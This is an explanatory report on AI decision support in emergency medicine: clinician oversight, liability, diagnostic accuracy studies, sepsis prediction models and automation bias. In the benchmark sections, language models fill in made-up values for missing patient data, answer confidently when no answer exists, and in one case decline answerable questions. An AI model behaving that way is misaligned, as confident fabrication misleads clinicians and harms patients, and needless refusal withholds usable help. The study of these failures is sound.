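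The main argument for this view is that a clinician at the bedside has information the software lacks. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* reports that Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, was helping in the emergency department when an elderly woman arrived with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's system flagged possible sepsis, and the charge nurse told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone and warned that her kidneys could not clear the fluid, which might end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give the fluids anyway. He refused, and a physician who overheard the argument ordered a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

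This is Hart's own account, the hospital declined to discuss the case, and nobody can know what the fluids would have done. People also remember their correct refusals better than their mistaken ones. Records usually show that a patient is on dialysis, so a better alert might have taken it into account. Other information is harder to supply. Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy researcher at Berkeley, told the magazine that models "will never have access to all of the data that the provider has", such as how patients walk or answer questions. A more accurate model working from the same record would still lack this information.

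Hart's case also does not fit the World Medical Association's definition well. The alert affected care as soon as it appeared, before any physician had reviewed it, and a nurse caught the problem. The association asks physicians to consult the other professionals on the team, but does not count them as the required reviewer.

Imamu Tomlinson takes a less strict view. He is a practising emergency physician and chief executive of Vituity, a healthcare organisation that promotes AI-enabled care. In Tom's Guide's *AI could transform healthcare for the better*, he is comfortable with AI "informing a decision" but not "owning" one, and he would not let it decide alone on life-altering treatment or on withdrawing care. His reason is that somebody has to weigh each patient's competing risks, incomplete information and personal circumstances.

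A clinician's authority means little if she cannot tell why the software recommends something. In *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment*, the American Medical Association therefore asks for information that physicians can "understand, evaluate, and trust". Its earlier *AMA adopts new policy aimed at ensuring transparency in AI tools* defines explainable AI as tools whose explanations a physician can interpret and act on when deciding about care.

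Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Automation complacency*, add a time limit. They call it "decision substitution" when an algorithm is so complex that nobody could assess all the factors behind its recommendation "within a reasonable clinical time frame", regardless of the vendor's label. Taken literally, this test would exclude much of ordinary medicine. An emergency doctor who acts on a radiologist's phone call does not assess every factor behind it either, though she can ask how sure he is and what he could not see. A looser test would be whether the clinician can find the facts most likely to change the decision in the time she has. For the 79-year-old, those are the age of the letter and the absence of any pharmacy record. A summary that showed both would pass, even if nobody could explain how the model chose its words.

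The clinical-judgement view also depends on clinicians keeping skills they might use less when they have the software. The emergency medicine organisations want trainees to show that they can reason clinically before they rely on AI. The World Medical Association asks hospitals to provide refresher training and simulations so that staff can override the software or work without it.

### Safety that does not depend on one person's attention

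Critics of this arrangement usually doubt that a busy person can look after patients and inspect software at the same time, not that clinicians know things the software doesn't. Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, calls it a "fragile assumption" that clinicians can do both. He and his colleagues imagine a specialist who thinks a thyroid nodule is a harmless cyst while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. Following the tool may lead to an unnecessary biopsy. Overriding it means writing a justification, reassuring the patient and accepting the blame if the tool was right. The clinician has full authority to reject the advice, but doing so takes more work and carries more personal risk than following it.

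Christopher Myers, a Johns Hopkins professor, describes the result in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025) as "an immense, almost superhuman, burden on physicians". Raj Ratwani, who directs a centre for human factors (the study of how people work with equipment) at MedStar Health, an American hospital group, gives a further reason for doubt. In Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026), he cites simulations in which 75% of physicians missed an error in AI-drafted replies to patients' online messages. Answering messages is a different task from treating a patient in an emergency, so the figure does not carry over. But Ratwani argues more broadly that people are poor at watching for occasional failures, and that a hospital shouldn't treat a human in the loop as a safeguard in all circumstances. Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter also consider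 human vigilance unreliable in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* (2024), and suggest ways to design systems that support it.

The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that if a model rarely errs, clinicians may stop looking closely and miss the few errors it does make, a risk it calls "vigilance decrement". The agency adds that over-reliance is a particular risk under time pressure or a heavy workload.

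Patients can be safer even when clinicians are less vigilant. Suppose an AI system is wrong in 100 of 1,000 decisions and clinicians catch half of those errors, so 50 get through. An improved version is wrong in only 20, but clinicians have come to trust it and catch one error in ten, so 18 get through. Clinicians now catch only two errors per 1,000 decisions, and they would cancel out that benefit by wrongly rejecting two of the 980 correct recommendations. Almost all the safety now comes from the software's accuracy, which clinicians cannot test at the bedside.

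Some faults also can't be detected from a single case. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) summarises an argument by W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan, who cites an algorithm that detected pneumonia on X-rays well at the hospital where researchers developed it but failed at others. It had learned features of that hospital's physical environment. A doctor elsewhere could not have noticed the fault from one X-ray and one score, but someone comparing hundreds of scores with the patients' eventual diagnoses could have. Similarly, a doctor who sees one misleading summary may put it down to bad luck, although the software could be making the same mistake for every patient whose pharmacy record is missing.

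### The moral crumple zone

If a clinician's check is weak but formally required, the clinician may take the blame when it fails. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) gives this problem its best-known name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the person closest to an automated system absorbs the blame for a failure she had limited control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and the people who built or bought it.

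Elish's main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Two workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water, and the reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve then opened as designed but stuck open, and water drained out. Backup water could not reach the reactor because another valve had been left closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed that valve's position. Misleading instrument readings made the operators think there was too much water, so they switched off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

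Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but points out that the control room gave them no direct reading of the water level and that managers had ignored repeated trouble with the clogged filters. The operators made the wrong decision because their information was wrong. A doctor who gives the 79-year-old a clot-dissolving drug after reading "Not anticoagulated" would be in a similar position, and an investigator could also truthfully say that she had failed to check.

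Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) apply the idea to medicine in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, warning that clinicians may unfairly be held legally liable for errors they could do little to prevent. Ratwani sees a precedent in electronic health records, where vendors typically write contracts that leave the liability with hospitals and clinicians. An essay on AIhub extends Elish's concept to the time before anything goes wrong, when people at the bedside continually correct a system's mistakes and the system gets the credit for being reliable. If nobody logged Hart's refusal as an error by the alert, the hospital's figures would make the alert look better than it was.

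The nurses' code of ethics conflicts with Elish's argument because it holds nurses to account even when technology fails. The code's position can be defended, since a nurse who knows that she will answer for giving the fluids has a strong reason to look at the patient before she follows the advice on the screen. But accountability can only improve decisions that the person is able to make differently. It gives the night team a good reason to ask the daughter another question, but it does not help them open a pharmacy record that the hospital cannot access at night. More recent findings from a think tank of the American Nurses Association (2026) list unclear accountability and extra mental workload among the risks of AI, which brings the association closer to the system-safety view.

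Those who hold that view want the hospital and the developer to do more of the safety work. While clinicians remain in the loop, Price would give them limited, clearly defined tasks, supported by training and continued monitoring. Ratwani wants hospitals to reassess their AI tools regularly. MedStar already lets staff report AI problems through its incident system, but Ratwani calls this "a weak solution" because staff may not realise that AI contributed to a problem. For the 79-year-old, this approach would mean a warning about the missing records and a pharmacist the team can phone at two in the morning.

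This approach works only if somebody foresees the gap and pays for the pharmacist. Price himself notes that many small or underfunded hospitals lack the staff and expertise to test AI locally, so they rely on their clinicians instead. Monitoring also tends to find a pattern only after it has affected several patients. Evidence that individual review fails does not show that committees and audits work.

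### The harm of leaving good advice unused

People who favour a larger role for AI start from the patients harmed by mistakes that emergency clinicians make without it. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to reduce diagnostic errors in emergency medicine* calls diagnostic errors "disturbingly common" in health care and describes how overload and limited information make them more likely in emergency departments. An incident report may record harm from a wrong AI recommendation, but nobody files one for a patient whom an unused AI second opinion would have saved.

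With the invented error rates used earlier, the software prevented 55 errors per 1,000 decisions when clinicians responded well to its advice and added 38 when they responded badly. The argument for using AI therefore depends on how clinicians respond to the advice as well as on its quality.

Some people want AI only as a routine second opinion. The bluntest is an unnamed chief executive of a medical AI start-up, who thinks it borders on "malpractice" for doctors not to consult the most advanced models already. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports the remark alongside a study in which an OpenAI model did better than physicians at emergency diagnosis. The chief executive has a financial interest in this view, but the argument does not depend on it. It would be hard to justify never asking a colleague who was often right when you were wrong and would answer in seconds.

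Most supporters of clinical judgement could accept a routine second opinion from AI because it leaves the decision with the clinician, but they resist making its use compulsory. The World Medical Association opposes making the use of AI a condition of a doctor's licence or payment, whereas a malpractice standard would put doctors under legal pressure to use it. For the night team, a second opinion could help just by prompting them to ask about a replacement for warfarin.

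Others want AI to act on its own and people to handle the exceptions. Under Price's long-term proposal, regulators would test AI as an independent tool that can work in places with little medical expertise, and experts would audit random samples of its decisions. This could widen access to care, since such places may otherwise have no specialist. Scientific American describes systems that could adjust a patient's oxygen or reorder an emergency department's queue with little human input. It also describes a pilot in Utah in which a chatbot renews prescriptions. Physician associations have opposed removing human oversight in the pilot.

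There is usually time to correct a mistake when renewing a long-standing prescription, but often not in an emergency, where the arrangement therefore depends on the system recognising which patients to pass to a person. The software that wrote "Not anticoagulated" raised no alarm, so nobody handling exceptions would have seen the case. Random audits come later and can easily miss rare errors. If a system makes a dangerous mistake in one of every 500 cases, an audit of 100 random cases has only an 18% chance of including one. Auditors would also have to find out which drugs each patient was really taking, because a wrong summary can match an incomplete record. The places with the fewest specialists may also be short of complete records and auditors.

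### Where the views agree

Almost no one in this debate defends untested software or clinicians who approve its output without checking it. The emergency medicine organisations ask for independent validation in time-critical work and for monitoring in real use. The World Medical Association accepts that AI may perform "specific, well-defined tasks" independently under human accountability, which partly matches Price's proposal. Stanford Medicine (2025) reports that a summit convened by the journal JAMA also called for better ways to measure AI's effects and for developers, clinicians, regulators and patients to share responsibility.

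They also largely agree on what a real check requires. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* says oversight is meaningful only if the clinician understands how the system fails, can inspect the underlying clinical information, has the time and authority to reject the system's output, and can carry on safely without the system. The clinical-judgement side thinks hospitals must meet these conditions. The system-safety side doubts that a crowded emergency department can meet them often enough, especially the requirement for time.

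There is less agreement on shared responsibility than there appears to be. The World Medical Association wants liability to reflect each party's role instead of "defaulting to a single actor", but it also says that final responsibility for diagnosis and therapy always lies with the physician. The two statements are compatible if the first concerns legal damages and the second professional duty. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviewed 140 papers, of which 27 dealt with accountability. Thirteen of those left responsibility with the clinician, while two pointed out that vendors, developers and workflow designers increasingly influence the decision. In a British interview study, *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, a doctor said "I'm the one signing the treatment orders" and asked how much of the blame for wrong advice belongs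 to the developers.

### The questions that divide them

Five questions separate the three views. Evidence could settle much of the first four, but the last is partly about fairness.

1. How accurate is AI advice when little is known about the patient? If its accuracy falls much faster than a clinician's as the record gets thinner, the case for clinical judgement is strong. If both do badly because both depend on the same old letter, the clinician's advantage comes down to what she can see and ask.

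2. How often do hurried clinicians detect wrong advice? The clinical-judgement view needs them to do so in real conditions, at night and with other patients waiting. They also have to notice when the software has left something out or failed to raise an alert, which gives them nothing to disagree with.

3. How often do they use advice that is right? A second opinion cannot help a patient if the doctor ignores it. The scepticism that protects patients from bad advice can also lead a doctor to reject good advice, so a hospital that trains its staff to distrust the software may gain on the second question and lose on this one.

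4. Do other arrangements work better than a check by the treating clinician? The alternatives include a second reviewer, software that abstains when an important input is missing, more staff, and audits. Each needs a comparison with the clinician's check at the same cost in time and money, because a minute that a nurse spends reviewing an alert is a minute away from another patient.

5. Who should answer for the harm when the advice is wrong? It matters who had control and what each person could have found out in the time available. But two people who agreed on all of that could still disagree about whether a professional who makes the final decision should carry the final responsibility. If the 79-year-old bleeds after a clot-dissolving drug, the candidates include the doctor who ordered it, the hospital that gave her no access to the pharmacy record, and the company whose software wrote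 "Not anticoagulated".

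## How accurate AI advice is when little is known about the patient

A study of 76 emergency patients in Boston is the most direct test so far of whether having little information about a patient harms AI advice more than it harms a clinician's judgement. The AI's accuracy fell less than the physicians' did.

### Seventy-six emergency patients in Boston

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) compared two OpenAI models, o1 and GPT-4o, with two fully qualified physicians on cases from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. This is the study behind Semafor's report that AI outperformed doctors. The models and physicians were given each patient's record as it stood at triage, after the emergency doctor's assessment, and on admission to a ward or intensive care. Each time, they listed up to five possible diagnoses.

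Two other physicians scored the lists on the Bond scale. A score of 5 means the list contains the exact diagnosis, and 0 means nothing on it is close to the diagnosis. The table shows how often a list scored 4 or 5, meaning it contained the right diagnosis or a very close one.

| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
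| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

With only the triage record, o1 succeeded on 11 fewer patients than it did at admission. The two physicians lost 18 and 15.

A success here means that the correct diagnosis appeared anywhere on the list, not necessarily first. In the same paper, a preview version of o1 included the correct diagnosis in 78.3% of 143 difficult published cases but put it first in only 52%.

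The sample is also small. For 51 successes in 76 patients, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 77%. o1 led the better physician by nine patients at triage and by two at admission. Because o1 and the physicians read the same cases, a paired comparison can detect a smaller difference than that wide interval suggests. The team found significant differences at the first two stages but not at admission. However, the study compared o1 with only two physicians, and no statistical test can make up for that. Both were specialists in internal medicine, and experienced emergency doctors might have done better at triage.

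The scoring also involved judgement. The two graders gave the same score to 54% of the lists they compared, which the paper describes as moderate agreement. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, explains that the same two people had also set each patient's final diagnosis from the full record. They could rarely tell whether a list came from a person or a model, so they probably did not favour the AI on purpose. The earlier version covered 79 patients, and its figures were one to three points lower for everyone, but the ranking was the same.

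All the patients had been admitted to general medicine or medical intensive care, so the study does not cover people the department sent home, some of them perhaps wrongly.

### What the triage nurse had already done

To produce the triage record, a nurse had already asked questions, decided which answers to write down and suggested an explanation. According to the earlier version, the record contained the patient's age, sex, main complaint, first vital signs, urgency score and way of arriving, together with the nurse's note and a presumptive diagnosis.

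The later records contained even more of other people's thinking, first the emergency doctor's reasoning and then the admitting doctor's assessment and plan. Some of the rise from 67% to 82% may come from reading what these doctors had concluded. The two physicians read the same records, so comparing them with o1 is fair, but neither result shows how well anyone would do with a patient nobody had yet assessed.

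Adam Rodman, one of the study's senior authors, makes a similar point in an interview with Narang (2026), *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* He considers language models very good at integrating information "that a physician curates", or at collecting a history by talking to the patient, but not at all good at the rest of the diagnostic process, such as examining patients, phoning people and investigating.

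The Boston physicians also saw only text, so they lacked the advantage most central to the clinical-judgement view, which is seeing the patient. Adam Hart noticed a dialysis catheter because he was looking at his patient. The study shows only who guesses better from notes, and a doctor at the bedside could close the gap or reverse it. Brodeur and colleagues call the emergency experiment a proof of concept, because emergency decisions are often more about urgency, immediate treatment and where the patient should go than about naming the disease.

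An emergency doctor may also care more about a diagnosis that could kill the patient overnight than about the most likely one. On 18 teaching cases, the preview version of o1, given only the triage presentation, listed a median of 92% of the diagnoses that experts had marked as ones not to miss. It did not do significantly better than the physicians or the older GPT-4.

Independent experts raised further problems in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield noted that the paper does not analyse where or for whom the model fails. Its errors might be concentrated among elderly patients, people who do not speak English or people with unusual symptoms. Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London doubted that Boston cases reveal much about "a 78-year-old in a London emergency department with a head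 injury", a patient very similar to the one in the invented case. Faisal's point is reasonable, though he has an interest in it because he leads a project to build a European alternative to American models.

OpenAI released o1 in December 2024 and has since replaced it. Newer models may well name more diagnoses correctly, but that would not show that they handle missing facts better.

### Tests with thinner and fuller records

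In *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, Wong had DeepSeek-V3, a language model, sort 236 patients into five levels of urgency using only what nurses had typed at triage in a Hong Kong hospital. Senior nurses who saw the same information set the correct answers. The model matched their answers in 54% of cases, and in 80% when the software also looked up the local triage guidelines and similar past cases.

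Without the lookup, most of the model's serious errors were overcautious. When the five levels were grouped into three bands, the model put 29% of patients in a band that was too urgent and 1.7% in one that was not urgent enough. The lookup reduced these figures to 13% and 1.3%. With it, the system also identified 124 of the 130 patients whose cases later proved serious, while the nurses who originally triaged them identified 117. The model had mainly lacked information about how this hospital sorts its patients, which is much easier to supply at night than a pharmacy record.

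Studies that start from complete records usually report higher accuracy. Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Performance evaluation of large language models*, gave five models the history, examination, test results and imaging of 154 emergency patients in Hangzhou. DeepSeek-V3 got the main diagnosis fully right in 83.1% of cases, compared with 61.5% for junior emergency physicians. But the study excluded patients with injuries or incomplete records, so the 79-year-old would have been ineligible for both reasons.

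*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 29 standard cases. The models did worst at listing possible diagnoses and better at the final diagnosis and at management. This fits the Boston figures, where o1 was also least accurate at the start, when the least was known about the patient, although the physicians' accuracy fell more steeply than o1's when they had less information.

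### Guessing well and noticing a gap

In the Boston study, o1 was always asked for a list, so it had no reason to reply that the record was too thin. A system can be good at guessing from little information and still be dangerous if it presents a guess made at triage as confidently as one made at admission. If o1 had attached 82% confidence to every list, it would have been about right at admission but would have overstated its accuracy at triage by 15 percentage points. A clinician who saw 82% both times would have had no warning that the triage list was less reliable.

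Older models had obvious trouble with partial information. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* reports that when Hager and colleagues tested 2024 language models on 2,400 real cases, the diagnosis could depend on how much information a model received and in what order. Tests of newer models can measure separately whether a model reaches the right answer and whether it recognises when the record does not contain one.

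*ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) did this with 16 clinical scores. One of them, CHADS₂, estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, age 75 or older, and diabetes, and two points for an earlier stroke or mini-stroke. A score of two or more means high risk.

Let *S*min be the lowest total the patient could have, *S*max the highest, and *T* the threshold. The missing facts make no difference if *S*min ≥ *T* or *S*max < *T*. If *S*min < *T* ≤ *S*max, the record is not enough to tell which side of the threshold the patient is on. The 79-year-old gets one point for her age. If the old letter says nothing about the other items, her total could be anything from 1 to 6, so she may or may not be at high risk. If the letter mentions diabetes, her total is at least 2 and she is at high risk whatever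 else is missing. That would be a good reason to ask what replaced her warfarin.

The models had to answer "Met", "Not met" or "Unable to determine". Watanabe and colleagues tested each model only on scores it had already explained correctly, so not knowing the rules cannot explain its mistakes. They first gave plain instructions to reply with the answer alone, then more cautious instructions to reason step by step and choose "Unable to determine" if uncertain. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the eight models, with arrows from the plain instructions to the cautious ones.

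| Model | Complete record (plain) | Gaps make no difference | Gaps leave the answer open |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 85% → 85% | 11% → 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 100% → 100% | 43% → 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97% | 93% → 93% | 57% → 77% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95% | 81% → 62% | 64% → 86% |

With plain instructions, GPT-5.2 gave a definite answer in most of the cases that had no definite answer. Telling the models to be cautious helped every model in the table on these cases, but Llama 4 Maverick then declined many questions it could have answered. Across all models and instructions, those that did better on one kind of incomplete case tended to do worse on the other. Asking a model to check its own answer in a separate session did not help.

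In 102 of the 125 wrong answers the researchers examined, the model had filled in a plausible value for the missing item and carried on. No one had instructed the models to do this. CDR-Agent, the rule-running program described earlier, did something similar when it set unmentioned features to "false", but its designers had told it to.

A physician wrote the test cases so that every item was clearly present, absent or missing, whereas real records contain ambiguous entries such as "?stroke". No clinicians took the test. Watanabe and colleagues assumed that people would score 100% because the task is simple arithmetic, which seems optimistic for a tired doctor working at night. The results show that the models do much worse than a careful reader would, but the test did not measure how tired doctors would perform.

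### Do models become more cautious, or ask?

*ClinDet-Bench* uses short written cases, whereas *ClinTraceBench* (2026) asks questions about patients' records over several visits. These include 1,500 questions that cannot be answered from the records, for which the correct reply is always "insufficient information". Four models wrongly answered between 1% and 12% of the 1,500 when given only the last visit, and between 9% and 30% when given the full record. A longer record may supply more material for building a plausible answer. The models seldom confused one visit with another, and a little over half of the genuine errors were made-up values.

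That is a difficulty for hospitals hoping to solve the problem by giving the software more information. A fuller record is still better for the patient if it includes the apixaban, but if the drug is missing, several hundred pages of other facts could make a confident wrong answer more likely. The same models did worst, or nearly worst, with no record at all, when they still answered 32% to 100% of the questions.

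Simulated consultations give similar results. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) tested leading models on 1,000 headache consultations with histories that ranged from full to sparse. The models did not become more cautious as the history got sparser, and they stayed confident even when they were wrong. The paper contrasts this with 97.5% accuracy for the same class of model when it had the complete history, including cases of bleeding around the brain. A patient may not mention the one symptom that distinguishes such a bleed, and an experienced clinician knows that this may be because nobody asked about it.

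*MedClarify* (2026) hid one type of information at a time, such as symptoms, past illnesses or laboratory results, and found that diagnostic accuracy fell. As a remedy, it proposes a system that asks follow-up questions chosen to suit the case.

In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) gave models from the Qwen, Gemini and GPT families the same 200 incomplete cases. Each model could make a diagnosis, ask for more information or hand the case to a clinician. In 137 of the 200 cases, the models did not all choose the same action. A hospital that switched models could therefore change which patients its doctors were asked to review, even if its records and rules stayed the same.

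Yang and Wu then gave Qwen extra facts, either selected for the case or picked at random. The selected facts had a clearer effect on whether Qwen made a diagnosis than on whether the diagnosis was right. Letting it ask or defer prevented some wrong decisions but also some correct ones. These results suggest some caution for clinicians, who might reasonably assume that when software asks a sensible question and then makes a diagnosis, the answer was enough to establish that diagnosis.

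Most of these experiments remove information, but the 79-year-old's team also had two sources that seemed to contradict each other. *ROUNDS* (2026) is closer to her case because it has a model diagnose a patient from evidence delivered in pieces, then tests whether it changes the diagnosis after a suggestion attributed to a particular source. Such a test needs both good and bad suggestions, because a model that always accepts them would do well when the relative was right but badly when she was mistaken.

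*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) removed either the correct option or the case description from examination questions, and also marked free-text replies on whether they acknowledged that something important was missing. How safe a model appeared depended on whether people or another model from the same company marked the answers. A vendor's figure for how often its software recognises missing information therefore means little unless the vendor says who or what marked the answers.

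### Sepsis scores and clinicians' suspicion

Risk models for sepsis have a longer track record in hospitals. Epic, an American health-records company, released one in 2018 that hundreds of hospitals adopted. In the best-known independent evaluation, published by Andrew Wong and others in 2021, the model performed poorly. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* reports that its area under the curve was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its positive results were right.

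One possible reason is that the original model used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors order antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so a model can learn to detect the doctor's suspicion instead of the disease.

An invented example shows how well this can seem to work. Of 1,000 patients, 40 have sepsis. Doctors suspect it in 30 of them and order antibiotics, and they also order antibiotics for 60 patients without sepsis. A "model" that looks only at whether there is an antibiotic order has a true-positive rate of 30/40 = 0.75 and a false-positive rate of 60/960 = 0.0625. For a yes-or-no score like this one,

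area under the curve = (1 + 0.75 − 0.0625) / 2 ≈ 0.84

The model looks good only after doctors have written orders. Before then, all 1,000 patients have the same score and the area under the curve is 0.5. The score reflects only what doctors already think, so it is useless for the ten patients they have missed. Blood cultures and lactate tests can reflect a doctor's suspicion in the same way.

A fairer test counts only the scores from before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting sepsis. Kamran and colleagues evaluated sepsis models this way in 2024. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) did the same for both versions of Epic's model, using 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. They counted the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture as the first sign of suspicion.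 Under this test, the original version's accuracy fell below a moderate level. The revised version, which Epic released in 2022 after addressing earlier criticisms of the method, lost very little accuracy.

| Health system | Area under the curve before sepsis criteria met | Before clinicians' first order | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases excluded: first hour, no blood count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
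| Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 0.82 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 0.89 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 20% | 20.0% |

The revised model is an improvement. When it correctly flagged a patient, it typically did so 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians acted, depending on the health system. As of August 2025, however, more than 100 organisations were still using the original version.

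The table's last column matters most when little is known about the patient. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if there is no blood count yet, because they vary too much. At Michigan, 30.1% of sepsis cases met the criteria within that hour and without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues excluded them. The fourth column, on flagged patients, assumes an alert threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases, which is about 42% of all Michigan's sepsis cases (60% of 69.9%). Many of the excluded patients may have been so obviously ill that nobody needed a score. Epic at least defines a situation in which staff should ignore the model, whereas the language models in the headache consultations showed no such limit.

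False alarms remain common even with a good area under the curve, because sepsis is rare. Of every 1,000 patients included at Michigan, about 41 would have sepsis. The model would flag about 25 of them, along with roughly 160 patients without sepsis.

### One patient or one score at a time

Accuracy also depends on what counts as a prediction. Epic's sepsis model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so one patient can have hundreds. Researchers often judge the model by each patient's highest score. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports an area under the curve of 0.86 by this method for 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. Checking hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours of a score lowered the figure to 0.62 and raised false alarms from about six to 24 for every correct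 alert.

They argue that the usual method overstates the model's accuracy because it uses the outcome to decide which scores to count. For a patient who develops sepsis, it takes the highest score in the eight hours beforehand and ignores earlier false alarms. Patients without sepsis tend to have short stays, which leave less time for a false alarm. A nurse looking at an alert does not know whether the patient will develop sepsis, so the hourly figure better reflects her situation.

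Wong and colleagues also found lower accuracy when they judged individual scores, but their figures for the next 12 hours were better, at 0.75 to 0.85. Their hospitals had adjusted the model to local patients, while Tuttle and colleagues tested the standard version. The Boston-area hospitals ran a silent trial, so the model's scores could not prompt the orders that researchers later used to identify sepsis. In the other study, the alerts were live and might have prompted such orders, although the rate of sepsis did not change after the new model was introduced.

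In the silent trial, 13.6% of the model's scores in the first two hours were over the alert threshold, compared with only 1.7% to 2.9% later, so alerts were most frequent when the record contained the least information. That is partly reasonable, since nearly three-quarters of the sepsis cases began within 12 hours. The model was also less accurate for older patients like the 79-year-old. For patients over 69, the area under the curve was 0.75 even by the more generous method, compared with 0.86 overall. About a third of older patients without sepsis crossed the threshold at some point.

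Both studies still depend partly on clinicians' suspicion, because it is part of the definition of sepsis they use. A patient counts as a case only if she had a culture and antibiotics as well as signs of failing organs. A patient whose sepsis nobody suspected therefore counts as not having it, and if the model had flagged her, the researchers would have recorded a false alarm.

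## Whether hurried clinicians catch wrong AI advice

When a sepsis score or an AI summary is wrong, the hospital relies on the clinician to notice. Estimates of how often clinicians do so vary widely between experiments. In a simulated trauma experiment, clinicians who already had the right answer switched to a wrong recommendation in only 2 of 31 decisions. In a mammography experiment, inexperienced radiologists misclassified about four in five images when the software suggested the wrong category. Much of this difference is probably due to whether clinicians had formed their own view before they saw the advice, and whether they had anything to check it against. Time pressure also seems to increase reliance on AI, but the measured effect is small and comes mainly from one experiment with pathologists.

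### Pathologists with a ten-second limit

In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues asked 28 experts, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure because some genetic tests become unreliable when a sample contains too few tumour cells. Each expert judged 20 images alone, then judged them again two weeks later with an AI estimate displayed. In both rounds, a countdown limited the experts to 10 seconds per image for half of the images. The AI estimates came from a working cell-detection model that was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest, partly because its training images came from only one of the three collections in the experiment.

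The advice helped on average. Without the countdown, the experts' estimates were off by 13.6 percentage points when they worked alone and by 11.7 with the AI. With the countdown, the figures were 15.3 and 12.2.

To count the cases where advice did harm, the team used a threshold of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. A case was harmful if the expert's first estimate was on the correct side of the threshold, but the AI's estimate and the expert's second estimate were both on the wrong side. This happened in 38 of 560 AI-aided estimates, or about 7%. In another 29, an expert who had been wrong followed the AI's estimate to the correct side. By this measure, following the AI led to slightly more new errors than corrections, even though the average estimate improved.

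The 7% is a share of all 560 estimates, including those where the AI was right or the expert had been wrong from the start. Wrong advice must therefore have overturned more than 7% of the initially correct judgements it contradicted. Rosbach and colleagues do not report how often the AI was wrong and the expert initially right. If it happened 190 times, wrong advice overturned 20% of those correct judgements, and if it happened 95 times, 40%. In the error formula given earlier, the 7% is part of *a*·*c* and gives little information about *c*.

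Some of the 38 changes might also have happened without AI. Pathologists often disagree about these percentages, and the same pathologist could easily estimate 22% one day and 28% two weeks later. Since no group repeated the task unaided, the experiment cannot separate such changes from the effect of the advice.

Nineteen of the harmful cases occurred under the countdown and 19 without it. The experts' estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points in the cases under the countdown, compared with 19.4 in the others. Rosbach and colleagues concluded that time pressure makes automation bias more severe but no more frequent. There are too few cases to support either half of that conclusion firmly. A rough calculation that treats the cases as independent gives a margin of error of about four percentage points for the difference in frequency and about 12 points for the 8.4-point difference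 in severity. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that they may have had too few cases to detect an effect on frequency.

### The pull of a number on the screen

There is better evidence that hurried experts lean on the AI more, because it draws on nearly all the images and not just the 38 harmful cases. Researchers often describe the influence of advice as a weight *w*, where

final estimate = (1 − *w*) × own estimate + *w* × AI estimate

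An expert who gives the AI's estimate a weight of 0 ignores it, and one who gives it a weight of 1 adopts it. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) re-analysed the same experiment and found that a measure of this weight averaged 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. At those weights, an expert whose own estimate was 20% and who then saw an AI estimate of 40% would move to 29.6% without the countdown and 30.8% with it. The difference was statistically significant but would seldom change a decision.

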